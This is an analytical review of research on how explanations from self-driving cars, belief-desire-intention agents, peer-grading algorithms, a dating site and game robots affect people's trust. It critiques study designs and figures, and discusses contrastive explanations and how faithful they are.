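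The students felt best when they heard only why the car braked and worst when they heard both messages, a pattern that did not match their driving. Koo and colleagues attribute the bad feelings to having too much to take in at once. The finding on feelings is less secure than the one on driving, because the averages printed in the paper run opposite to the scoring it describes. Students who heard why, with or without the other message, also rated the car higher on a scale combining "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". The researchers interpret this as greater trust, but a driver can find a car dominant without trusting it.

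"Obstacle ahead" gives only part of the reason for braking. It identifies what the car has detected, but the driver has to infer the purpose, which is to avoid a crash. That is easy with an obstacle, but if the car brakes for a ball, the same kind of message would leave out the child who might run after it.

Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a simulator study of 39 people in which drivers preferred more information, even though it might have slowed their response to hazards. In Koo's experiment, by contrast, drivers found the fullest message the least pleasant but drove most safely with it. So while a person still shares the driving, neither drivers' preferences nor the amount of information is a good guide to safety.

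### When the car should speak

Koo and colleagues gave every message before the car braked, so they could not test whether timing mattered. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested timing in a simulator. Lionel Robert, who teaches there, says in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations promote trust "only if they are given before the car takes actions". For example, if an accident has blocked the road ahead, the car should mention its new route before taking it.

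An early explanation needs enough lead time for people to take it in. Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tried to measure this with a computer game in which 17 people collected coins of whatever colour the screen named. They took 2.58 seconds on average to respond, close to the three seconds that an earlier model had predicted. This is weak evidence about cars, since there was no vehicle and the "explanation" was a single word. If three seconds is roughly right, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 40 metres while its passenger absorbs the message. Advance explanations suit lane changes and detours, but in an emergency, such as a ball rolling into the road, the car cannot wait that long and has to give its reason while braking or afterwards.

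Late explanations may still be useful. Bairy and colleagues cite a study of AI systems in which explanations beforehand helped people anticipate bias, explanations afterwards helped them understand what had happened, and having both led to the most accurate trust. The Michigan result is about how much people trusted the car, and a late explanation could improve the passenger's judgement without raising trust.

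*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested a car that sometimes says nothing. In the study, 41 people wore a virtual-reality headset and rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. On some rides, the car spoke immediately about every event. On others, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the selective car less interruptive, rating it 2.1 for interruption on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the car that always spoke. Average trust was nearly identical, at 4.96 for the selective car and 4.95 for the other.

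That average combines opposing preferences. Passengers who already trusted self-driving cars tended to give the selective car the higher trust rating, while those who began with little trust tended to prefer the talkative one (the correlation was 0.72). Some passengers took silence about a visible pedestrian as sensible restraint, but another said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." Wary passengers may therefore value a message largely because it shows that the car has noticed something, and "pedestrian ahead" would show that without stating a purpose.

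### When the stated reason is wrong

If explanations affect trust, wrong ones should damage it. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues tested this in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), an online study in which 232 people watched videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, with the same correct driving but different explanations. In one scene the car slows for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation is "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second version the car gives the wrong reason, a cyclist. In the third it also gives the wrong action, saying that it is merging right.

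| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on it instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The fall in confidence surprised the researchers, since the driving had not changed. Confidence fell further when the misreported action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. The comparison probably exaggerates how much passengers would notice, because everyone saw the same scene with right and wrong explanations, which made the difference hard to miss. Every video came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether an accurate one is better than none. Even with accurate explanations, most people said they would rather take control themselves.

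Whether passengers are mistaken to lose confidence depends on where the explanation comes from, and they can't tell that from the explanation alone. If it draws on the same perception that steers the car, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may also misjudge how fast the person will move, and a passenger is right to worry. If a separate program writes the explanations, its errors are weak evidence of how well the car drives. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the driving and explanation systems, so that passengers can judge each one on its own, but concede that this could mislead people if the systems are in fact connected.

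Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, examined whether a car could avoid the problem by being vague. In the study, 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three simulated rides of about four minutes, and the car drove correctly on all of them. On one ride the car gave specific explanations, of which one in 22 was wrong. On another, 12 of the 24 specific explanations were wrong; the car might say that a green traffic light was switched off. On the third it spoke only of "vehicles", "road users" and "traffic signs", words broad enough to hide any such error.

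Passengers felt about equally safe with the vague explanations and with the specific ones that were correct except for one error, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had expected them to feel safest with the vague explanations. When half the explanations were wrong, perceived safety fell to 3.9 and anxiety rose from 2.8 to 3.9. Passengers also wanted more strongly to take over than on the vague ride, but the increase over the ride with one error was not statistically significant.

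This experiment comes closer than the other vehicle experiments to Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust. When the explanations were specific, passengers felt less safe as the car's perception appeared less accurate. But the researchers put the errors in the explanations and did not change how the car drove. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to signs of bad perception, but not whether their trust would depend on how well the car drives.

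Vague explanations remove even those signs. General words like "road user" made one passenger less anxious because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". But the car would have used the same words even if it couldn't tell a cyclist from a pedestrian.

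## An agent that works out its reasons from its goals

The explanations in the driving experiments mostly came from the researchers or from other participants, so they could not show how a real car makes decisions. Some agents, however, have explicit goals, beliefs and preferences in their programs, and software can assemble a true explanation from these, though it may be long. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens such explanations by leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the alternative the user had in mind, then tests whether people trust an agent more when it gives the shorter version.

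### Programs built from beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores what it takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who saw people as planning agents, and to Rao and Georgeff's logic of beliefs, goals and intentions. A programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with a condition and a list of steps. The agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, finds the plans whose conditions fit those beliefs, and commits to one.

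In Malle's theory, people explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are likes and dislikes, such as a fondness for snow. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues add valuings to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents as preferences between options.

Their running example is an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university. A machine in the kitchen dispenses a free coffee-like substance to anyone with a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes nice coffee, and a shop a few buildings away sells good coffee at a price. A goal-plan tree sets out these options by breaking the goal down until only actions are left:

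- Get coffee (choose one option)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do these in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one option)
      - Fetch own card, if the agent has one
      - Fetch a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (go there, take a pod, get coffee)
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (go there, pay, get coffee)

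The agent can choose an option only if its condition holds. Actions also have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, and postconditions, which become true once it has acted. For example, being at the shop is a postcondition of going there and a precondition of getting coffee there.

### Six reasons for fetching a card

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Ann is out, a colleague could have lent a card, and the agent has enough money for the shop. A user asks why it fetched its own card. Winikoff's algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree in four steps:

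1. It collects the goals above the action, but skips those that only offer a choice, since "I wanted coffee" adds nothing to "I wanted kitchen coffee". One goal remains, which is to get kitchen coffee.
2. It collects the conditions that made the action possible. These are the conditions on the options taken, and the preconditions of this action and earlier ones, except those that an earlier step made true. Here, the agent had its own card, and a staff card was available.
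3. At each choice, it collects the failed conditions that ruled out other options. Ann was not in her office.
4. It treats every option that was available but not taken as one the agent liked less. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

That makes six factors. The algorithm handles some choices differently. If the agent always takes the first available option on a fixed list, the algorithm ignores preferences and only has to rule out the options higher on the list. If no two options can ever be available together, the chosen option's condition already implies that the other options' conditions were not met.

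The preferences are the least reliable part of the explanation, because the algorithm infers them from the agent's choices. If the program had picked the kitchen over the shop at random, the user would still hear that it preferred the kitchen, and an arbitrary choice would look reasoned. The example is also a little odd, since the visitor in the original scenario cares most about quality and the kitchen coffee is the worst of the three. *Why Bad Coffee?* deals with such cases by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance. The agent can then explain that it settled for worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer, which is much more informative than stating the preference alone.

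### Asking "instead of what?"

Researchers call the alternative in a contrastive question the foil. A user who asks "why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" has named the foil and shown that the agent doesn't need to explain the trip to the kitchen.

Winikoff uses the foil as a filter. Write *A*(*X*) for the set of goals above the action *X*, and *A*(*F*) for the set above the foil *F*. A full explanation draws on everything in *A*(*X*). A contrastive explanation draws only on

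*A*(*X*) \ *A*(*F*),

which are the goals above *X* that are not also above *F*, and on the lowest goal that the two share. The shared goal counts only as the point where the agent chose between them. The algorithm keeps the preconditions of *X* but drops those of earlier actions, on the assumption that a user who asks about *X* found nothing surprising before it.

The two cards sit side by side in the tree, so they have exactly the same goals above them, and *A*(*X*) \ *A*(*F*) is empty. The lowest shared goal is to get a staff card. Only two of the six factors survive:

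| Factor | Where it comes from | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No |
| Had its own card | Condition of the action | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Condition of the kitchen option | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Condition that ruled out office coffee | No |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Choice between cards | Yes |
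| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Choice between places | No |

In plain English, the agent had its own card and would rather use that than borrow one.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the user had asked "why did you fetch your card instead of going to the shop?", the same rules would remove nothing. The card and the shop share only the top goal of getting coffee, so every factor below that goal would stay in the answer, including Ann and the colleague's card. If the user just asks "why?", the algorithm works out the answer for every possible foil and keeps any factor that appears in at least one of them, which for this action means all six. The agent can therefore give its two-factor answer only to someone who names a nearby alternative.

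*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a different method, from planning research. The software answers a contrastive question by building the plan the user had in mind, which includes the alternative action, so that the user can compare it with the original. The goal-plan tree needs no second plan, but it cannot show the user how the alternative would have turned out.

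To measure the savings, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and up to five levels. For every action in every tree, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each possible foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. This is because, under the rules, a full explanation grows with every level above the action, every option along the way and every precondition of an earlier step, while a contrastive explanation leaves out the earlier steps and everything above the point where the fact and the foil diverge. He also found large savings in two existing trees, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. These figures give every possible foil equal weight, but real users ask about the alternatives they expected, which may lie further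 away in the tree.

### The pancake robot and the rescue drone

A shorter explanation is an improvement only if it serves the listener at least as well. Winikoff collected 161 responses to an online survey and analysed 104, after dropping 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to a short set of questions about trust were inconsistent with their answers to a longer set. The participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. About a third of them saw full explanations, a third saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. The software generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand.

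On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. With no explanation, they were 3.33 and 3.5. However the scores are paired, median trust was lowest with full explanations and at least as high with contrastive explanations as with none. People trusted the agent significantly more when it gave the shorter, contrastive explanations than when it gave full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). No other difference was statistically significant.

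The participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. In two scenarios, those who read a full explanation were less sure of this than those who read none. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula in one, and the drone flew to a charging station in the other. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. He also cites a similar result from a health app for children with diabetes, where explanations made the children less likely to follow the app's advice, possibly because they already knew what it told them.

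Length may not fully explain the difference in trust. Participants did not rate the full explanations as significantly worse in quality, or as more likely to have the wrong amount of detail. The full explanations also had other faults. In the published wording, the robot takes ingredients from the cupboard because it has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, and wants to collect everything it needs. There is a worse fault in the last two drone scenarios, where the drone is delivering supplies but its full explanation mentions a task to "guide the first responder", which belongs to another scenario. The contrastive versions leave this out. Participants rated their trust in the drone straight after these two scenarios, so the mismatched goal may account for some of the lost trust. However, the pancake explanations have no such error, and the difference in trust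 was at least as clear there.

The results give little evidence about how a reason leads to trust. People who saw contrastive explanations reported understanding the system better in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance. Trust in a system also correlated with people's general trust in technology (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone), so some of it was there before the agent had explained anything. Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate, but the results don't show whether a short reason would have raised trust just as much in a robot that behaved badly.

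### The wrong alternative

At the end of the survey, all the participants saw both explanations of each action and chose between them. Their preferences varied by scenario:

| What the system did | Contrastive reason | Factors in full explanation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were at home | 5 | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | 3 | Contrastive |
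| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | 4 | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | 4 | Full |
| Gave supplies to a responder | It was there with undelivered supplies | 7 | Neither |
| Flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | 7 | Neither |

Length does not explain this pattern, since people had no clear preference in the two cases where the full explanation was longest. Winikoff has a better explanation for the pancake case. The software used throwing the pancake as the foil, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready and kept only the fact about the spatula. But few people expect a robot to toss a pancake. They were probably wondering, if anything, why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, and the contrastive answer omitted the one fact that explained the timing.

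The charging station example seems to contain the same mistake, although he does not discuss it. The drone had agreed to guide a responder and then flew off to charge. An onlooker would want to know why it left the responder. It left because its battery was low. But the software used charging the battery as the foil, so it explained why the drone flew to the station instead of charging on the spot. The low battery appears only in the full explanation.

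These are also the two scenarios in which the full explanation made people less sure that the system had acted correctly than no explanation did. So people chose the version that had lowered other people's confidence, and a developer who asked users what they liked would have picked it too. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, which avoids the mismatch but requires them to know what the alternatives were. Davies and Esfandiari's method in *Ex-Plan* also depends on the user to supply a foil, and they concede that users may not know which one is relevant, especially when several were plausible.

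Another, less obvious drawback of the filter is that none of the six contrastive answers mentions a goal. "I have a spatula" resembles what Malle calls an enabling factor. If mentioning goals earned trust, the full explanations should have done better, since they all mention one. But the full explanations were also longer and clumsier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning goals.

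None of the twelve explanations includes a preference either, although earlier studies had found that people like explanations with preferences best. In one study described in *Why Bad Coffee?*, 109 people ranked five explanations of how an agent got its coffee. The two they ranked highest both compared the options, for example by saying that the office coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko surveyed people about a software assistant. They again found that people favoured explanations with preferences, and also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. All three contrastive answers about pancakes had a single factor. The survey that used the twelve explanations may therefore have underrated contrastive explanations by testing them without preferences.

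### When to speak, and what to include

A robot that explained everything would be tiresome, even if each explanation were short. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* describes a survey on when people want a kitchen robot to explain its actions. The 33 participants, all from universities, read up to six scenarios in which the robot did something unexpected. In one, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that a participant wanted an explanation (odds ratio 3.30, 95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

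The participants then rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.4 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.1 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.9 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.3 |
| Its overall goal | 1.6 |
| The action alone | 1.5 |

For the dishwasher, the key fact is that the door is closed. Adding more information lowered the ratings somewhat, but leaving out the key fact lowered them much more.

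The poor rating for goals seems to contradict a larger study. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, had 468 people in the UK rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot, all derived from a goal tree. Explanations with both a goal and a belief had a median score of 42 out of 49, those with only a belief 38, those with only a goal 36, and those that merely restated the action 20. The results probably differ because the descriptions of the kitchen scenarios had already given the robot's task, so repeating the goal was useless. Kopecka and colleagues gave only the action, such as preparing a meal. Contrastive explanations also leave out what the listener is assumed to know when they drop the goals that the fact and the foil share, and they go wrong when the software misjudges what the listener takes for granted.

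The kitchen researchers turned their findings into two algorithms. The first determines when the robot explains itself. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains itself and adds the action to the list, so it explains each new sequence only once. The second algorithm determines what the explanation includes. It collects the conditions of the plans that the current plan belongs to, finds the next step that will change one of those conditions, and reports the condition and the step. For example, the robot would explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going over to open it.

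The method is simple enough to run on a real robot, though the researchers tested it only in a simulation and did not measure trust. The list records which action followed which, but not why. So if a robot had once explained that it was going to the dishwasher first because the door was closed, it would give no explanation the next time, even if it was now going there because it had forgotten the cups.

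### Why these reasons are faithful

A BDI agent's reasons can be faithful because the explanation cites the same conditions the agent used to make its choices. If the explanation mentions that Ann was out, the program checked whether she was in and would have had another option if she had been. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, note that these agents typically log their past beliefs, goals and actions, and that software can select the relevant ones on request.

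A tree alone is not always enough, because it describes what the agent might do in general, while real agents repeat actions, restart plans and sometimes fail. A cleaning robot may pick up rubbish ten times in an hour for slightly different reasons. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore take the explanation from a time-stamped record of what the agent believed and did. When asked why the robot picked up rubbish at step 2, their program reports that there was rubbish at the robot's location at step 2 and none at step 1, and lists the goals the robot was pursuing. They also tighten the rule on preferences for agents that take the first suitable plan on a list, so that the program reports a preference only if the agent has separate information about one. Where the record has gaps, the explanation may leave factors out or include unnecessary ones, but by design it should not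 include false ones.

Davies and Esfandiari also work from the log, and look for the moment when the foil became impossible. In their main example, a household robot orders beer online instead of getting one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would give the explanation that no beer was available. Theirs also identifies when the robot looked in the fridge and stopped believing there was beer. The owner can then check whether the robot overlooked a bottle.

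Another of their examples shows that a reason can be true, short and still nearly useless. A self-driving car turns left at a junction where it normally turns right. The condition that separates the two plans is that the car's route choice was no longer "right". A passenger who heard only this would learn that the car turned left because it had decided to. The informative reason is a heavy traffic warning earlier in the log, which caused the car to change its route.

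Faithful reasons can also rest on false beliefs. If the coffee agent relied on a camera that missed Ann behind her monitor, it would believe she was out and truthfully give that as its reason for ruling out office coffee. None of these studies tested whether users catch such errors.

### What a neural network lacks

A neural network has no goal-plan tree. Training produces a very large set of numbers, and nothing among them is labelled as a goal, a condition or a rejected option. An algorithm that works up from an action through the goals above it therefore can't be used on a neural network.

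One substitute is to model the agent from its observed behaviour. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) record what an agent does and describe each situation in terms people understand. They then estimate how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation, and what tends to happen next. A person proposes goals the agent might have, such as delivering soup in a cooking task, and the method calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour points to each goal at a given moment. It can then answer a "why" question by showing whether an action brings the goal closer. Winikoff suggests that this approach could extend contrastive explanations to other kinds of agent.

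Dennett would be content with such reasons as long as they predicted what the agent did. But they describe a pattern in its behaviour, and the process that produced it may have been quite different. They also depend on someone thinking of the right goals to test. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that reliability conflicts with clarity. For a complex model, the most reliable explanation would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the clearest might be so simplified that it misleads.

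Some researchers have used a language model instead of an algorithm to explain what BDI agents do. They give the model the agent's current beliefs and goals and let users ask it questions. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) warns that nothing guarantees that the model's answers match the agent's reasoning. It also cites a user study in which people found explanations from a language model less understandable and less trustworthy than ones that filled in a fixed template.

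Developers can also have a language model write the plans that a BDI agent carries out. *AgentSpeaX* cautions that this may make decisions harder to trace because generated plans lack a stable structure. Even a perfect record of how the agent followed its plan would omit the reasons for choosing that plan, which would remain inside the language model. Similarly, if the travel assistant that avoided the short connection in Detroit runs on a language model, it may have no stored condition about connection times for a developer to look up, and its own account of the choice may be unfaithful.

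## Peer grades, dating matches and an agent's numbers: how much to reveal

Developers can choose how much of a program's working to show, even when the program has no stored goals to base a reason on. They might describe the procedure in a sentence, add the data behind a particular result, or print the numbers the program computed. People trusted Winikoff's full explanations less than his short ones, but the full ones were also clumsier, so it is unclear whether the amount of detail itself affected trust.

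### A lower grade than expected

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), one of the earlier experiments on this question, grew out of a dispute over homework grades. Students in a large university class noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair, but were upset again when the instructor announced the original grades along with the adjusted ones. Kizilcec tested whether the same thing would happen under controlled conditions.

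The study took place in an online course where students graded each other's essays. The 103 students in the study also graded their own, which showed what grade each expected. An algorithm estimated how harsh and how accurate each grader was and corrected the final grades for both. Earlier research had found that such corrections made peer grades about 30% more accurate. Most students in such courses assumed that the final grade was a simple average of their peers' grades.

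Every student received the adjusted grade with one of three randomly assigned messages. For 39 students, the message called it "the grade you received from your peers", although the algorithm had adjusted it. Another 34 were told that the algorithm had corrected for their peers' bias and accuracy, and which statistical method it used. The remaining 30 read the same explanation and also saw each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had calculated the final one.

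The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the student's own.

| What the student saw | Disappointing grade | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
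| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw scores | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When students saw only their grade, those disappointed by it trusted the system much less than the others did. This gap disappeared when students saw a description of the procedure, but returned when they saw the raw scores. The effect of the message depended significantly on whether the grade had disappointed the student (p = 0.035), but the message had no significant effect across all students.

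Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restored trust and that the extra data then removed the gain. But the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students closed partly because disappointed students trusted the system more (by 0.70) and partly because satisfied students trusted it less (by 0.48). Kizilcec treats the second change as no change, which is reasonable with about 17 students in each cell of the table. But the first change is not much larger, and the paper does not test it directly, because it only compares disappointed with satisfied students under each message.

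Seeing the raw scores may have lowered trust by confusing students, who rated their own understanding lower than did students who read only about the procedure. The scores may also have drawn attention away from the fairness of the method and back to the unwelcome result. Kizilcec could not decide between these explanations, and adds that disappointed students may have claimed not to understand in order to protect their self-image. Students may also have had a decent reason to trust the grade less if they could see that four classmates had scored the same essay very differently.

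The trust score also includes understanding as one of its four components, so the experiment cannot show that understanding led to trust. Another component is about the peers, so the score does not measure trust in the algorithm alone.

### Two matches, five or ten

Kizilcec could not study pleasant surprises because too few students underestimated their grades, but a later experiment included them. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) invented a dating site, smartmatch.com, and had 227 single people in the United States answer its questions about their interests and the traits they wanted in a partner. The participants read that the site normally produced five "Top Picks". Some then got five, while others got two or ten with a note that this was unusual. Within each group, people received a detailed explanation of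 the algorithm, a concise one or none, so each combination had about 25 people.

According to the researchers' abstract, detailed explanations raised trust and the feeling of understanding when the site delivered fewer or more picks than promised. Concise explanations worked better when it delivered the promised five. Penn State's account of the study, *To explain or not?*, instead reports that a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten picks and that only those who got two needed the detail. The abstract is probably more reliable. In both accounts, people wanted the least explanation when they got what the site had promised.

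Participants could also ask for more information about their results. According to Penn State, their wish to know how the system worked depended on whether it had met their expectations. People with ten picks were curious too, though Sun had expected them simply to be pleased. Her co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggests that a surplus can also be unsettling, because someone with ten matches may wonder whether their criteria are too loose, just as someone with two may wonder what is wrong with them.

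More detail thus seems to have helped disappointed daters but hurt disappointed students, most likely because the two experiments added different things. The dating site's longer explanation gave more detail about how the algorithm worked, so it was closer to Kizilcec's description of the procedure than to his raw scores. This is a guess, since neither experiment tried both kinds of detail, but it suggests that asking what kind of detail to reveal is more useful than asking how much.

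The dating study also shows that a rise in trust is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. The researchers decided how many matches each person would get before that person answered any questions. People received two matches because they had been assigned to the two-match group, so no description of a matching algorithm could have accurately explained that number.

### Three robots and a river of lava

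In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared giving a reason for an action with only describing the action and with showing the numbers behind it. Participants imagined being space explorers trapped in a dome on another planet, depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots, each of which succeeded once and failed once.

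All the robots made the same moves, because a single program chose them. The program had learned by trial and error to score every action *a* it could take in a situation *s*. The score, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates how much future reward the action will bring, and the program always took the action with the highest score. The robots differed only in what they expressed while moving. One gave reasons in everyday language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed the *Q* scores without labels.

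The participants were 96 university students taking an AI course and a group of people recruited online who knew nothing about AI or programming. The second group had 53 people according to the 2021 paper, but 83 according to the version published in 2024. Both versions report the same test results, so one of the counts may be a mistake. Everyone ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed. In this table, "level" means that the rankings did not differ significantly.

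| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first; moves and numbers level | Reasons and moves level; numbers last |
| Worth a second chance | Reasons first; moves and numbers level | Reasons and moves level; numbers last |
| Understandable | Reasons, then moves, then numbers | Reasons and moves level; numbers last |
| Intelligent | Reasons, then numbers, then moves | All level |
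| Friendly | Reasons, then moves, then numbers | Reasons, then moves, then numbers |

The robot that gave reasons did best overall, but the right-hand column gives less support to the claim that reasons build trust. People without an AI background had no significantly greater confidence in a robot that justified its moves than in one that just announced them. They clearly preferred the robot that gave reasons only for friendliness, partly because it also made jokes ("I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!"). Some of these participants liked the plain announcements because they could check that the robot went where it had said it would. Wary passengers in the *When2Talk* experiment valued messages for much the same reason.

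The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet thought the robot displaying them was more intelligent. The same program controlled all three robots, so the numbers were not a sign of greater intelligence. In their written comments, students took the numbers as proof that an algorithm was at work, and several expected to use them for debugging even though they couldn't interpret them. A small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. Even that would not have helped much with debugging, because a *Q* score shows that the program rates "right" above "left" but not why, and the program doesn't record the reason.

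People without an AI background had different reasons for giving the numbers credit. One participant wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision. This group ranked the numerical robot last on every quality except intelligence, and even there they did not rank it above the others.

Ehsan and colleagues attribute both reactions to mental shortcuts. In their account, students who work with algorithms learn to associate mathematics with logic and with things they can fix, while other people associate what is hard to follow with a mind cleverer than their own. The comments are good evidence that participants thought in these ways, but the researchers acknowledge that it is conjecture that training, or the lack of it, produced the shortcuts.

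The program had used the numbers to choose its moves. The reasons came from a separate language system, built to produce what a person might plausibly say while doing the same thing. So for most qualities, participants ranked the invented reasons first and the numbers last or tied for last. This is understandable, because nobody had told them what the numbers were.

### When people want a reason

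These experiments suggest that surprise makes people want a reason, and that detail helps them only to the extent that they can use it.

The first part has better evidence. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) calls the need for explanation "triggered", and in the survey about the kitchen robot, surprise steeply raised the demand for explanations. But the statistical model in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* implies that about four in ten people who were not surprised at all would still want an explanation, compared with about nine in ten at the middle of the surprise scale.

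Interviews in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from AI explanations, give some idea of who the four in ten might be. Several participants had little interest in the reasons for a prediction that matched what they expected, and one would "not even waste my time" on them. But two participants who weren't puzzled by a prediction still wanted an explanation they could use. One, who was estimating house prices, wanted reasons to give to anyone who complained of being overcharged. The other, whose family history had already led them to expect the predicted 80% risk of diabetes, wanted to know which parts of their health records mattered most, so they could change something.

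The kind of surprise also matters. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants who saw a robot act unexpectedly without failing wanted to see the situation from its point of view, but after a failure they were more concerned with fixing it.

Of the three experiments on how much to reveal, only the dating study created surprises on purpose. Kizilcec measured the gap between expected and received grades but did not ask whether students wanted an explanation. The idea that disappointed students read the messages more closely is therefore an inference from psychological theory. Ehsan and colleagues did not measure expectations.

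### Detail that people can use

The second part of the mechanism fits Kizilcec's results if the raw scores confused students, though the scores may instead have lowered trust by reminding them of the bad news. It fits the dating study if users could follow the longer explanations, and their greater sense of understanding is some sign that they could. Length by itself seems to matter little. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, showing the AI's reasoning at length raised agreement no more than showing it briefly.

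The unlabelled numbers only partly fit the mechanism. People who couldn't make sense of them had less confidence in the robot, as it predicts. But the AI students were impressed by the numbers, even though most couldn't use them either. So detail that readers can't understand can still make a system look clever, without helping them understand it.

Detail can also surprise people. In *The Impact of an Explanation-Induced Expectation Violation*, de Zoeten found that explanations that clashed with people's expectations lowered their trust in the system and made it seem less fair. This could also explain the effect of showing raw scores, since a student who had assumed that grades were simple averages would discover that an algorithm had adjusted theirs.

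Springer and Whittaker (2018) saw something similar in *What Are You Hiding?*, a small study of 41 people. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience while a meter showed how positive or negative the software judged their text to be. For some of them, the software also highlighted each word according to its effect on the meter. One man saw "family" marked green, for positive, although his own family experiences were bad.

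The researchers calculated how accurate people thought the meter was, on a scale from 1 to 7. With *v* for the number of points by which the meter missed the writer's own judgement of the text, and *t* equal to 1 with highlighting and 0 without, their estimate is

accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74*v* − 1.41*t* + 1.06*tv*.

When the meter agreed with the writer (*v* = 0), highlighting lowered the rating from about 7.0 to 5.6. Each point of disagreement lowered the rating by 1.74 without highlighting but only 0.68 with it. The two lines cross at 1.41 ÷ 1.06, or about 1.3 points of disagreement, so highlighting lowered the rating below that point and raised it above. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) offers a reason for the drop, drawn from theories of conversation. People normally explain themselves when something has gone wrong, so an unneeded explanation may make users suspect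 that something has.

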